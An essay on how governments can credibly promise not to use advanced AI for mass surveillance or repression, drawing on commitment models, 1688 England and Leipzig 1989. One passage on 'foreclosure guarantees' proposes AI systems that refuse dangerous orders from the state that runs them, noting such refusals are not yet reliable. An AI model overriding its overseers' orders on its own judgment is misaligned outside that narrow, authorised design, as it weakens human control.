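# How a State Can Credibly Commit Not to Turn Advanced AI Against Its Own Population

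## Why a government's promise of self-restraint is hard to believe

A commitment is credible when other people have reason to believe it, either because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes or because breaking it will by then be impossible. Economists have used this idea to explain trouble with public debt, taxes and inflation, and international relations scholars have used it to explain why some wars start. Credibility is also a problem when a government acquires AI that can monitor, classify and communicate with millions of its citizens at once, and promises never to use it against them. Even if citizens think the promise is sincere, they still have to work out what would make the government keep it years later, under different leaders or during a war.

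### What the promise covers

Such a promise rules out mass surveillance, the use of AI to find and punish political opponents, and state persuasion that is covert or backed by threats. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, instead distinguishes between states that gather information to target people who do, or might do, something the authorities want to prevent, and states that control what information reaches people. One of its examples of targeting is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China's Xinjiang region, which combines data from cameras, wifi and police checkpoints and flags individuals as risky based on patterns in their behaviour. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, which compares how countries govern AI, lists influence operations alongside biometric surveillance and social scoring as uses that are incompatible with any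 government's obligations to its population.

A government can conduct mass surveillance without wiretaps or cameras by buying location records from a broker and having a model read all of them. OpenAI's understanding with the US Department of War excludes domestic mass surveillance even when the data is commercially available, according to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post by an author at OpenAI.

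The promise doesn't rule out ordinary police work with AI. A detective can use face recognition without breaking it if there are grounds to suspect someone of an existing crime, a judge has issued a warrant, and a defence lawyer can later challenge the evidence in court. Such targeted policing starts from a suspected offence, whereas mass surveillance searches everybody's data for something to suspect. Police can move gradually from one to the other. Barez and colleagues cite the London Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition at protests, which courts reviewed months later. Surveillance can also do harm without any arrests. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, worry most about the chilling effect, in which people who expect a permanent record of what they do stop doing the things a democracy depends on.

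### The borrower who can refuse to repay

A loan to a king shows the difficulty in its simplest form. The king asks merchants for money and promises to repay it with interest in a year. He benefits from making the promise, since they won't lend without it. A year later he has spent the money, the merchants have no higher court to appeal to, and he gains nothing by repaying them. Keeping the promise is no longer in his interest, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Merchants who foresee this refuse to lend, which leaves the king worse off than if he had been able to bind himself to repay.

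Even a well-meaning government can have trouble making a believable promise of self-restraint. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that would rather nobody built on a flood plain and announces that it will provide no dams. Once houses stand there, protecting them is the right thing to do. Everyone knows this in advance, so people build the houses and the government builds the dams. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that this can happen even when a government and its citizens have the same aims. Similarly, a cabinet that sincerely dislikes surveillance could decide after a bombing that scanning every message is now the best policy.

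Kings did borrow, all the same, and the usual explanation is reputation. Let G be the one-off gain from breaking the promise, b the yearly benefit of being trusted, and d, a number between 0 and 1, the weight the ruler places on next year compared with this one. A ruler who breaks his word takes G now and loses b in every later year, on the assumption that nobody trusts him again. Next year's b is worth db to him today, the following year's is worth d²b, and the whole series adds up to db/(1−d). He therefore keeps the promise as long as

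G ≤ db/(1−d).

In the model of government borrowing in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, a sovereign likewise repays as long as the short-run benefit of repudiating its debt is smaller than the long-run loss from a ruined reputation.

Suppose that trust is worth 10 a year and that cheating would bring in 50. At d = 0.9 the right-hand side is 9/0.1, or 90, so the promise holds. At d = 0.5 it is 5/0.5, or 10, so the promise fails. Only the ruler's patience has changed, and with these numbers the promise fails once d drops below 5/6, about 0.83. War has often pushed rulers below that threshold, because a sovereign fighting for survival heavily discounts the future, as North and Weingast (1989) observe in *Constitutions and Commitment*.

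A rule is self-enforcing when those able to break it have their own reasons to obey it, even without an outside enforcer. The inequality describes one way to achieve this. Another is to add a veto player, a person or body whose consent the ruler needs before he can change the rule or use the power. A collapse in the ruler's patience then matters little, provided the veto player remains patient.

Some economists doubt that reputation does much to make governments repay even their debts. Bulow and Rogoff argued that loans to small developing countries depend on direct sanctions, and that a good repayment record does not increase what such a country can borrow. If they are right, a government's wish to be well thought of is a weak reason to believe any promise it makes, and a penalty that someone can actually impose is a better one.

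### How AI changes each term

Advanced AI increases what a government can gain by breaking a promise of self-restraint. Repression has always needed large numbers of informers, clerks and policemen, and AI can do much of their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that it could identify dissenters at scale and keep the people who work for a regime loyal. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that a state with good enough AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it puts any pressure on the government.

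How far G rises is less clear. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the regime sets its threshold for "risky" low, it sweeps up harmless people and provokes a backlash; if it sets the threshold high, it misses real threats. Better software does not remove this dilemma. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of ten million are organising serious resistance, and that a system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It catches 990 of the organisers but also flags about 100,000 people who are not organising anything. These false alarms harm a government that cares about its legitimacy, but they help one that is content to frighten people in general. The dilemma therefore limits G least in the regimes where a limit is most needed.

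Advanced AI lowers the yearly benefit of trust, b. States have needed their people's labour, taxes, military service and everyday compliance, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has done more than elections to keep governments attentive. If AI systems produce much of the output and their owners pay much of the tax, a population that objects to its government has less to withhold. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can tax its citizens lightly and rarely listen to them. North and Weingast describe an older precedent, in which Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews, who had been lending to him, once Italian merchants could lend him more.

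*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with rentier states to argue that legislatures should tax AI before governments lose their reason to look after people. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies have spent freely on their citizens but given them little say in how they are governed, which is the more relevant warning. The advice about timing still holds, because people can bargain for limits on the state only while it needs something from them.

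AI could lower or raise d. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to press governments into adopting AI quickly, and a government that sees itself in a race may treat every year as an emergency. But a ruler whom AI has made secure expects to stay in power for decades and so has reason to be patient.

The ruler's patience protects citizens only if the penalty for breaking the promise arrives, and abuse of AI may entrench the ruler so firmly that it never does. If s is the chance that the ruler is ever punished, the condition for keeping the promise becomes G ≤ s·db/(1−d). In the patient case above, with G at 50 and the limit at 90, the ruler gains by breaking the promise if s is below 50/90, or about 56 per cent. Secrecy lowers s because people cannot punish a breach they have not noticed. Surveillance of journalists and opposition parties lowers it further, because they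 would organise the punishment. If s reaches zero, so does the right-hand side, however much the ruler cares about the future. G also stops being a one-off gain, because a ruler whom nobody can remove collects it every year.

### Patell and Guest on restraint toward other states

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a related problem. It supposes that the United States might soon have AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other countries, and that those countries might go to war to prevent this. The United States would then have a selfish reason to convince them that it will hold back, and the paper examines the ways it could try.

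Private diplomatic assurances are the least credible kind of promise. They are "cheap talk", meaning that a government loses nothing by making or breaking them. A government planning an attack would therefore give the same assurances as a peaceful one. Tying hands means arranging in advance to suffer a loss for breaking a promise but not for keeping it. A public pledge does this a little, because a leader who breaks it loses face at home and abroad.

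Sunk costs are expenses that a state bears at once, whatever it does afterwards, such as mobilising troops to show that it is ready to fight. They can demonstrate resolve, but they are a poor way to demonstrate restraint. An aggressive state wants to avoid an early war even more than a restrained state does, since it is waiting for its chance to dominate. It will therefore spend whatever the restrained state would spend, so the spending does not help rivals tell the two apart.

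Reducible costs, which a state pays up front and recovers by behaving well, work better in theory. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large stock of AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked anyone. They acknowledge that a state that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then to attack. A deposit large enough to deter may also be too large for any politician to approve, and an aggressor with powerful AI might take the chips back by force.

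The most ambitious option is a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the forbidden act very difficult or impossible whatever the state later wants. Examples include locks built into chips and AI systems that lack the dangerous ability or refuse to use it even when ordered to. Nobody can yet make such refusals fully reliable. Outsiders would also need to be confident that the state has no secret second system and that the restricted system will not help build an unrestricted successor.

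Two problems affect all of these. The power shift problem is that a penalty that deters a state today may not deter it once AI has made it far stronger. A fine that looks enormous now may be small relative to an economy that AI has multiplied. The type shift problem is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change, so good intentions today are weak evidence of good intentions later.

In the paper's formal model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It accepts a penalty m that it will suffer if it ever attacks. State B sees m and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B doesn't, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive A would gain V − m by attacking, so it refrains only if V ≤ m. This is the same condition as for the king's loan, with m in place of db/(1−d). When it holds, both kinds of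 state accept the penalty and refrain from attacking, so B never learns which kind it faced, and its confidence rests entirely on the penalty.

For the type shift, let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before the advantage arrives, L what B loses if A attacks, and c what B loses by going to war. B refrains from war only while p ≤ c/L. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from subjugation, it will tolerate at most a one-in-five chance that A turns aggressive. This assumes that an aggressive A would attack, so it applies when the penalty for attacking is smaller than the prize, V. A penalty at least as large as V would restrain whoever came to office, so it seems better to put more effort into penalties than into the character of leaders.

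Patell and Guest think the United States would find it very hard to make its restraint credible to rivals who are certain that it will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. It might still succeed by combining several measures with some technical breakthroughs. Patell and Guest consider it more realistic that rivals will be unsure of at least one of these things, in which case much weaker measures may reassure them enough to keep the peace.

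### When the audience is the state's own people

Citizens cannot threaten a preventive war, but the state depends to some extent on their work, taxes, votes and data. In one respect, this makes a domestic promise easier to secure than a foreign one. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. Voters whose own messages the government has been reading have a strong motive to punish it, because they are the injured party. They can also do so in small ways, such as refusing to install an app or voting out a minister, whereas a foreign power may have few options between a protest and a war.

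In other respects, citizens are worse placed than a foreign government, which acts as one body and has its own spies. Citizens have to coordinate, because one person's refusal has almost no effect, and the state can use surveillance to detect and disrupt that coordination. The kind of government also changes routinely at home, because elections can change who is in charge. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, analysed economic policy when farsighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. She found that if the short-sighted kind is likely enough, a simple rule can be worth having, because it restrains a short-sighted government a great deal and does little harm under a farsighted one. Amador and Phelan (2018), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, similarly model government debt when a government can switch unseen between a type that cannot default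 and one that can.

People may also misjudge how binding a promise is, believing an empty one or doubting a firm one. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, start from the fact that an ill-motivated president can copy every word of a well-motivated one. Such mimicry has sometimes worked, at least for a while, and they mention Eisenhower's denial that American spy planes flew over the Soviet Union. They are more interested in the well-motivated president who cannot prove good intentions and so goes without powers that voters would gladly have granted. They propose that such a president accept constraints that would hurt an ill-motivated one more. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, gave the war and navy departments to two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, who would see inside information and could raise the alarm if his strategy strayed from the public interest.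 Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that a president who accepts such constraints gives up some control over policy.

*When the Guardrails Come Off*, from the Toda Peace Institute, points out that outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards in a classified military or intelligence AI system work or exist only on paper. Their beliefs about how constrained a government is can therefore be very wrong, and they might distrust a government that is firmly bound.

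### Five questions for any such promise

A head of government's pledge may not bind successors, intelligence agencies or private contractors, and Barez and colleagues argue that liberal states have long made exceptions for themselves in matters of "security".

A government's promise of self-restraint is hard to believe if the public can't tell when it is broken. Stokey shows that a central bank may do better with a cruder policy instrument if the public can see it directly. Similarly, a blunt ban with a visible breach may be more useful than a subtle standard that only insiders can apply. The record so far is discouraging. Barez and colleagues list secret risk-scoring systems that legislators learned about only from leaks, including Quiet Skies, an American programme for airline travellers. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* has to rely on publicly documented cases and credible reports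 for evidence of such uses, so a country with a weak press can look cleaner than it is. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes monitoring and freedom-of-information tools specifically for government AI.

A government's promise of self-restraint is hard to believe if the government could break it and then escape punishment. Courts offer little security if the government can replace the judges, and elections offer little if it has learned to steer voters.

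People's behaviour, such as whether they lent the money, installed the app, or moved out of the territory, is better evidence than opinion polls of whether they believed the promise.

If a government has kept a promise of self-restraint that nobody had reason to break, that proves little about the promise. Better evidence comes from years when the government was frightened or had much to gain from breaking it.

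## England after 1688: Parliament's hold on the Crown

The Stuarts, who took the English throne in 1603, were usually short of money and often broke their word to get it. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London at 10 per cent interest and promised to repay it after a year. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders recovered their principal only in 1628, under his son Charles I. Historians call these forced loans, because the Crown obtained them by threats. When it demanded another in 1626, it jailed some leading refusers and pressed others into service abroad. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants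 had left in the Tower of London for safety, and many of the merchants went bankrupt.

Laws against some of this already existed. Judges ruled against royal grants of monopoly in 1601, and in 1624 Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing trades. North and Weingast describe how the kings got around both. A king could issue a proclamation, have his own courts enforce it, and rely on the Star Chamber, a royal court with the last word on such matters, to overturn judgments he disliked. He also paid the judges and could dismiss them, as the Stuarts dismissed Chief Justices Coke and Crew. Parliament's main hold on him was its power to grant taxes, but in the 1630s Charles I collected new customs duties without its consent. If the duties had covered his costs, he could have gone on ruling without calling Parliament.

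Civil war followed, then a republic, and then the return of the Stuarts in 1660. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to towns so that it could shut its opponents out of their elections. The rechartered towns elected 104 members of Parliament in the mid-1680s, and only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep James II from the throne. James then turned on his own supporters too, and they joined the Whigs to depose him in 1688. Parliament gave the Crown to the Dutch prince William of Orange and his wife Mary.

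### What the settlement changed

The settlement took away most of the methods the Stuarts had used. Only Parliament could now raise taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit government spending. The king could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, or rule by proclamation through courts of his own. He could no longer dismiss judges at will, since removing one now required a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament.

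The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the Mutiny Act of the same year forbade him to form one without it. Parliament passed the Mutiny Act for a short term and came to renew it about once a year, so the army would lose its legal basis if members did not renew it. North and Weingast doubt that Charles I's opponents could have won if he had possessed a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, adds that a king who meant to crush Parliament by force would now have to break the law at an early stage, while his opponents still had time to organise.

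Parliament also put the king's income on a short lease. James II had received most of his revenue for life, whereas William received the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. Cox measures the difference by asking how much of a monarch's income Parliament could threaten to end, discounted for the delay. If T is the yearly revenue that lapses in n years, P the permanent revenue and r the discount rate, the threatened share is

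T(1+r)⁻ⁿ / (P+T).

William and Mary had revenue of about £2.9 million a year, of which about £0.7 million counted as permanent. With a one-year limit on the rest and a discount rate of 10 per cent, Parliament could withhold 69 per cent of the present value of the Crown's revenue. For James II the share was 7 per cent.

### North and Weingast's argument

North and Weingast argue that a ruler can win trust either by a long record of keeping his word or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking it. They find such records rare, because war so often made rulers put immediate needs ahead of future credit. The Stuarts had good reason to protect their credit and defaulted anyway. The settlement therefore added a constraint that would hold when reputation failed. The king could still respond to a crisis, but only with Parliament's agreement. Its members represented people with wealth to lose,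 so they would let him change the terms of a loan only if the change suited them too.

North and Weingast give two reasons why the king would respect Parliament. Parliament's side had dethroned two kings within forty years, so the next king had to take the threat of being dethroned seriously. In return for a larger say in government, Parliament also voted William enough tax to pay for his war against France, which removed his main motive for seizing money by other means.

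North and Weingast think the division of powers kept Parliament, whose members were no more high-minded than the Stuarts, from confiscating property itself. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, and the Lords had to assent, while independent courts protected contracts and property. They also argue that because Parliament had dismantled the royal machinery for regulating trade in 1641, neither side had the staff or courts to interfere in that way after 1688. Rebuilding even a small version would have alarmed everyone who expected it to grow. The Whigs, who drew much of their support from commerce, also preferred a government that left business and the courts alone. North and Weingast acknowledge that the Crown grew weaker in the later eighteenth century, and that the check on Parliament weakened with it.

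### Whether lenders believed it

Lending to the government rose after 1688, as it should have if lenders believed the new promise. In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income. By 1697, after nearly a decade of war with France, it owed almost £17 million, or about 40 per cent. In 1694 the government offered subscribers to a £1.2 million loan the right to incorporate as the Bank of England, and they took up a third of the loan on the first day and all of it within about two weeks. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The increase in lending is impressive because it came during a major war, when earlier rulers had tended to default.

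The interest rates are weaker evidence. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used the accounts of the Corporation of London, which governed the city and borrowed from private lenders. In these accounts, London interest rates fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century and briefly matched Amsterdam's, at 4 per cent, in 1680. After 1688 the two cities' rates diverged until the 1730s. Because London's rates had been falling for years before the settlement, it is hard to credit the settlement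 with all of the later fall.

Cox replies that the amount lent is a better test than the interest rate. Lenders who distrust a king would rather lend him less, and for shorter periods, than charge him a higher rate, which would make default more tempting. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but it had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. War alone does not explain the increase, because Parliament authorised loans worth about 5 per cent of royal income a year under Charles II and James II, and 46 per cent in 1699 and 1700, when the country was at peace.

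Cox disagrees with North and Weingast about which change gave Parliament its hold on the Crown. In his view, deposing a king was too dangerous to be much use as an everyday threat. Cutting off his money was a better threat, but doing so with troops in the field risked losing the war, so the king could doubt that Parliament would do it. Parliament's solution was to punish ministers. The king could act only on a minister's advice, and Parliament could force out any minister whose advice it disliked by threatening to withhold money, a threat it seldom had to carry out. It also began to specify in detail how the government could spend each grant, and to audit the spending. Without short-term grants of revenue, Cox argues, this checking would have been wasted effort, because Parliament could have done little about what it found.

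### Who held the vetoes

The same constitution did not always reassure lenders. Stasavage (2002) observes in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* that most members of Parliament were landowners, who paid the land tax that serviced the debt and could have gained from a default. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the Commons. The Whig party protected them because its landowning members wanted the financiers' support on issues such as religion, the succession and war with France, and because its leaders could usually get members to vote together.

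In 1710 the Tories, the party of landowners hostile to the debt, took over the ministry and won a landslide in the Commons. Shares in the Bank of England fell 20 per cent between July and early November. The government had to pay higher interest on new long-term loans, and in 1711 it forced holders of short-term navy debts to exchange them for shares in the new South Sea Company. The Whigs still had a majority in the Lords until Queen Anne created twelve Tory peers in 1712. Rates fell to new lows after the Whigs regained control in 1715. Peace also helped lower rates, and the statistical test in Stasavage's article uses only a few loans, but the fall in Bank shares in 1710 is hard to explain without politics.

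A French plan from 1715 shows even more clearly that a representative assembly may not protect a state's creditors. The Crown was close to bankruptcy, and the duc de Saint-Simon, an adviser to the Regent, urged him to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. Most of its members would come from the provinces, while most of the king's creditors were in Paris. Stasavage recounts that Saint-Simon expected the assembly to choose default over new taxes, which would spare the Regent the blame.

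Some of North and Weingast's larger claims have not survived this debate. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, conclude that 1688 did not suddenly make property rights secure, and Cox agrees that it did little to change how the courts enforced existing ones. A narrower but still important claim survives. Parliament could make the Crown keep its promises about money, even in wartime, because it controlled the Crown's funding and renewed it at short intervals. Creditors could rely on this as long as their allies held a veto.

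### Yearly consent to government AI

A legislature could treat the security services' use of AI as Parliament treated the army. Police and intelligence agencies could run AI systems on the whole population's data only under an authorisation that expired after a year, along with their funding, data access and computing power for that purpose. The US Congress already attaches expiry dates to some surveillance powers. A power with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it, so the government has to come back and account for how it has used the power. The English precedent suggests that the authorisation should also name the permitted purposes, that auditors should check that agencies keep to them, and that a minister should lose office if the auditors find a breach.

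Cheap AI weakens the legislature's control of money, which was the strongest part of the English arrangement. Soldiers needed food and pay every week, so an army without funds would soon fall apart. A trained AI model can run on computers the state already owns, with some electricity and a few engineers. Suppose an agency has an income of 100, split like William's, with 24 permanent and 76 lapsing within a year. If its surveillance programme costs 100 to run, losing the 76 cripples it. If AI cuts the cost to 20, the agency can run the programme indefinitely on the permanent 24, however the legislature votes. Charles I was in a similar position in the 1630s, when he had almost enough revenue to do without Parliament.

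Computing power and data may therefore give a legislature a better hold than money does. An agency that owns its chips can keep using them for years after its authorisation lapses, but one that rents computing capacity from a body outside its control can lose it the same day. A legislature can also cut off access to new data, and records of where people live, travel and work become less useful with age. But nobody can easily take back data that an agency has already copied, or remove what a model has already learned from it.

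The legislature would also have to close off substitutes for what it withholds. Parliament insisted on controlling new loans because a king who could borrow freely would hardly feel the loss of a tax. Its veto mattered most before the money was borrowed. Once a loan existed and the taxes behind it fell short, Cox notes, either side could cause a partial default by refusing to approve new taxes. For AI, the substitutes include records from private brokers, free trials from contractors and data from allied intelligence services. A yearly vote on the agency's budget would do little if the agency could get the same capability from any of these.

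A breach involving AI may also be harder to notice. A king who raised an illegal army had to recruit, house and feed thousands of men, which warned his opponents. An agency can switch an AI system from detecting tax fraud to detecting political dissent by changing a few instructions, without hiring staff or doing anything outsiders would see. The law would work better if it banned an earlier, more visible step, such as combining tax, health, phone and travel records in a single system. North and Weingast's point about the machinery dismantled in 1641 supports this approach. It is easier to stop people from building such a system than to guarantee that every later government will use it well. The drawback is that the police could not use the combined records for legitimate investigations either.

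A year may be too long between votes if AI systems change substantially within months. Parliament's first customs grants to William lasted six months, and a legislature could start with terms of that length and extend them as it gained experience. Shorter terms wouldn't make legislators more willing to switch off a surveillance system after a terrorist attack, just as Parliament hesitated to cut off funds for an army in the field. Ministerial responsibility would let them remove a minister who misused the system while keeping its lawful parts running. William's bargain with Parliament also suggests giving the police good tools for investigating particular suspects under warrant, which would weaken their motive to use forbidden ones.

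Yearly consent is a much weaker check when one party controls both the government and the legislature. Cox notes that parliamentary audits declined sharply once the Whigs became dominant after 1714, and regards this as typical of one-party rule anywhere. The danger is greater with surveillance than with debt, because the ruling party may spy on the opposition and use what it learns to keep its majority. In the 1680s the Crown used a cruder method for a similar purpose, issuing new town charters to influence who was elected to Parliament.

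One possible remedy is to give the opposition a veto by law. Renewing a mass surveillance power could require a two-thirds vote, for example, or the signature of an auditor whom the opposition appoints. This follows from Stasavage's account of the Whigs, in which creditors needed an ally who could block a change. The veto would work only if the ruling party could not pack the body that holds it, as Queen Anne packed the Lords. The opposition could abuse the veto to extract concessions on unrelated matters, so it would be sensible to limit it to powers that cover the whole population and exclude ordinary warrants.

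### The people without seats

Most people in England had no part in the bargain of 1689. *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, an essay sceptical of the usual account, points out that most men outside the propertied classes could not vote and that Parliament went on to uphold slavery. The Bill of Rights did not limit Parliament's power to confiscate property. Taxes rose from 1.2–2.4 per cent of national income under the Stuarts to 8–10 per cent afterwards, and the money went largely on wars with France.

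Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, argues that governments were creditworthy partly because they excluded people from power. Between 1250 and 1750, European city-states borrowed at rates an estimated 4.7 percentage points lower when merchants, who did much of the lending, held more than half the seats on the governing council. The rest of the population paid most of the taxes that serviced the debt. Britain moved the same way after 1714, when taxes on goods rose to 72 per cent of revenue, from 43 per cent during the preceding war. In eleven European countries between 1789 and 1913, making ministers answerable to parliament went with lower borrowing costs only where fewer than half of adult men could vote. Other differences between the countries may explain part of these correlations, but they suggest that a veto makes promises credible to the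 people who hold it, perhaps at the expense of others.

A legislature might therefore renew an AI surveillance system every year because its members and their voters expect it to watch somebody else, such as migrants or a religious minority. The Whigs' alliance with the financiers shows that a group with few seats can get protection if a larger party needs its support, as a minority whose votes can swing elections might. Another approach is to give legislators a personal stake. The men who ran the Dutch Republic had invested heavily in its debt, and the historian James Tracy thinks this explains its cheap borrowing. A law could likewise require any mass surveillance system to cover legislators on the same terms as everyone else. That might make them more careful, but it would also give the government their private messages, which it could use to pressure them when they vote on its powers.

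Foreign residents usually cannot vote in national elections, and children cannot vote at all. They have no support to offer a party in exchange for protection, so a yearly vote protects them only if other people care about them or a judge can refuse the power on their behalf.

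## Leipzig, October 1989: repression needs people who obey

East Germans in 1989 had none of the ways to constrain their government that Parliament had with William of Orange. The ruling Socialist Unity Party controlled the legislature, the courts and election results, and it had never promised to spare protesters. In 1953 half a million people had joined a revolt, which the regime put down by force. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) describes mass demonstrations as unheard of from then until 1989. Yet on 9 October of that year the authorities threatened to shoot and then let 70,000 people march round the centre of Leipzig. Their reasons for holding back did not come from East German law. A ruler needs many people to carry out repression, and opponents who act together can deter him from trying it.

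### The evening of 9 October

The marches grew out of Monday prayers for peace in Leipzig's churches. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts the first march on the city's ring road at about 5,000 people and reports that the police were too surprised to intervene. The museum estimates that up to 20,000 marched a week later. On 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, people protested in many other towns. The next day the party leader, Erich Honecker, ordered his regional secretaries to prevent further "riots" from the outset.

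Hans-Hermann Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999) reconstructs the authorities' plan. The police commander in Leipzig, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 people, drawn from the police, interior ministry reserves, secret police, army and factory militia, a part-time force of workers. Another 5,000 party members and officials had instructions to argue with the crowd. If a march formed anyway, the police would split it, surround the pieces and arrest the "ringleaders". The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, told its officers to carry their pistols at all times and to stop Western journalists from reporting on demonstrations. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* records that hospitals cleared whole wards, called in staff for the night and prepared extra blood.

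The police had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators. Tens of thousands arrived within a quarter of an hour, and by half past six more than 70,000 were moving along the ring road. At 6.35 Straßenburg got the interior minister's decision that the forces should protect themselves instead of attacking. The ministry's staff in Berlin were watching live pictures without sound, and their chief saw no way to push such a crowd off the road. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in Leipzig, then ordered the forces to act only if attacked. He also asked Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, whether to break up the march at the main station. By the time Krenz rang back, the marchers had passed it.

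Accounts differ over who made the decision. In the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, Hackenberg revokes the order to attack on his own authority because he cannot reach Honecker by telephone. In Hertle's account, the minister decides first. Krenz later claimed the decision as his own. Schneider, in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*, says it is still unclear whether there was a special order to shoot that day. In all of these versions, a few officials decided within minutes, without clear instructions from the top, while facing more people than they had planned for.

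Hertle thinks the size of the crowd broke the authorities' will to act. The marchers also gave them no excuse to use force, since activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to refrain from violence. Kurt Masur, conductor of the city's Gewandhaus orchestra, a pastor, three of the party's district secretaries and others jointly called for calm. Many of the people meant to suppress the march did not come. Only one militia battalion turned up at full strength. Five militia companies had between 40 and 58 per cent of their members, and the rest had stayed at home or changed sides. The next day a police report described a widespread view among Leipzig's officers that police methods could no longer deal with the protests.

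East Germans soon behaved as if they believed the regime would not shoot. About 250,000 people marched in Leipzig on 23 October, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. The marches peaked on 6 November, when Lohmann puts the crowd at more than 300,000 and the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *November 6, 1989* puts it at up to 500,000. The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November.

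### One general in Beijing

Four months before the Leipzig march, the Chinese army cleared student protesters and their supporters from the centre of Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army, refused to take part. The record of his trial, which leaked in 2025, is more complicated than his common reputation as the general who would not move his troops.

On 18 May 1989 Xu left the hospital, where he was recovering from kidney stones, to receive his orders. According to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he was to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, with weapons and ammunition, to reach Beijing by 20 May. Xu told his superiors that the protest was a political movement and should be handled by political means, that good and bad people were mixed in the crowd, and that whoever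 carried out the task might become "a sinner of history". He thought his unit should obey but was unwilling to take part himself. He then telephoned the order to his army's political commissar.

*Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reports that Xu's fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead them after all. By then Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the party's military commission, had already removed him from command. The 38th Group Army went without him. Residents blocked it on 20 May, but on 3 and 4 June soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders and killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates cited in The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. A military court tried Xu in 1990, and he spent five years in prison.

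Others shared Xu's doubts. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals wrote letters asking for a peaceful solution, and the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, declined to enforce martial law. None of this stopped Deng Xiaoping, the country's paramount leader. According to Torigian, those who obeyed did so because they believed that rejecting Deng meant rejecting the party. The dissenters also acted separately, so the leadership could ignore some and remove others. In Leipzig, about half the members of several militia companies stayed away at the same time, and Honecker could not be reached. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. But Beijing shows that a large crowd and a brave commander may not be enough to stop a crackdown when the rest of the chain of command obeys.

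### Why officials obey, or don't

Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, build a model around this dependence. A ruler chooses a policy, which may be legal or illegal, and many administrators, such as soldiers and policemen, then choose how much effort to put into it. An administrator who helps with an illegal policy risks punishment later, because the ruler can guarantee impunity only while he stays in power. The expected punishment is

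T(ē) · K(e),

where e is the administrator's own effort, ē is the average effort of all of them, K is the penalty and T is the chance of having to pay it. K rises with e, since the most active torturers have the most to answer for. T falls as ē rises, because a ruler whose police work hard is less likely to lose power.

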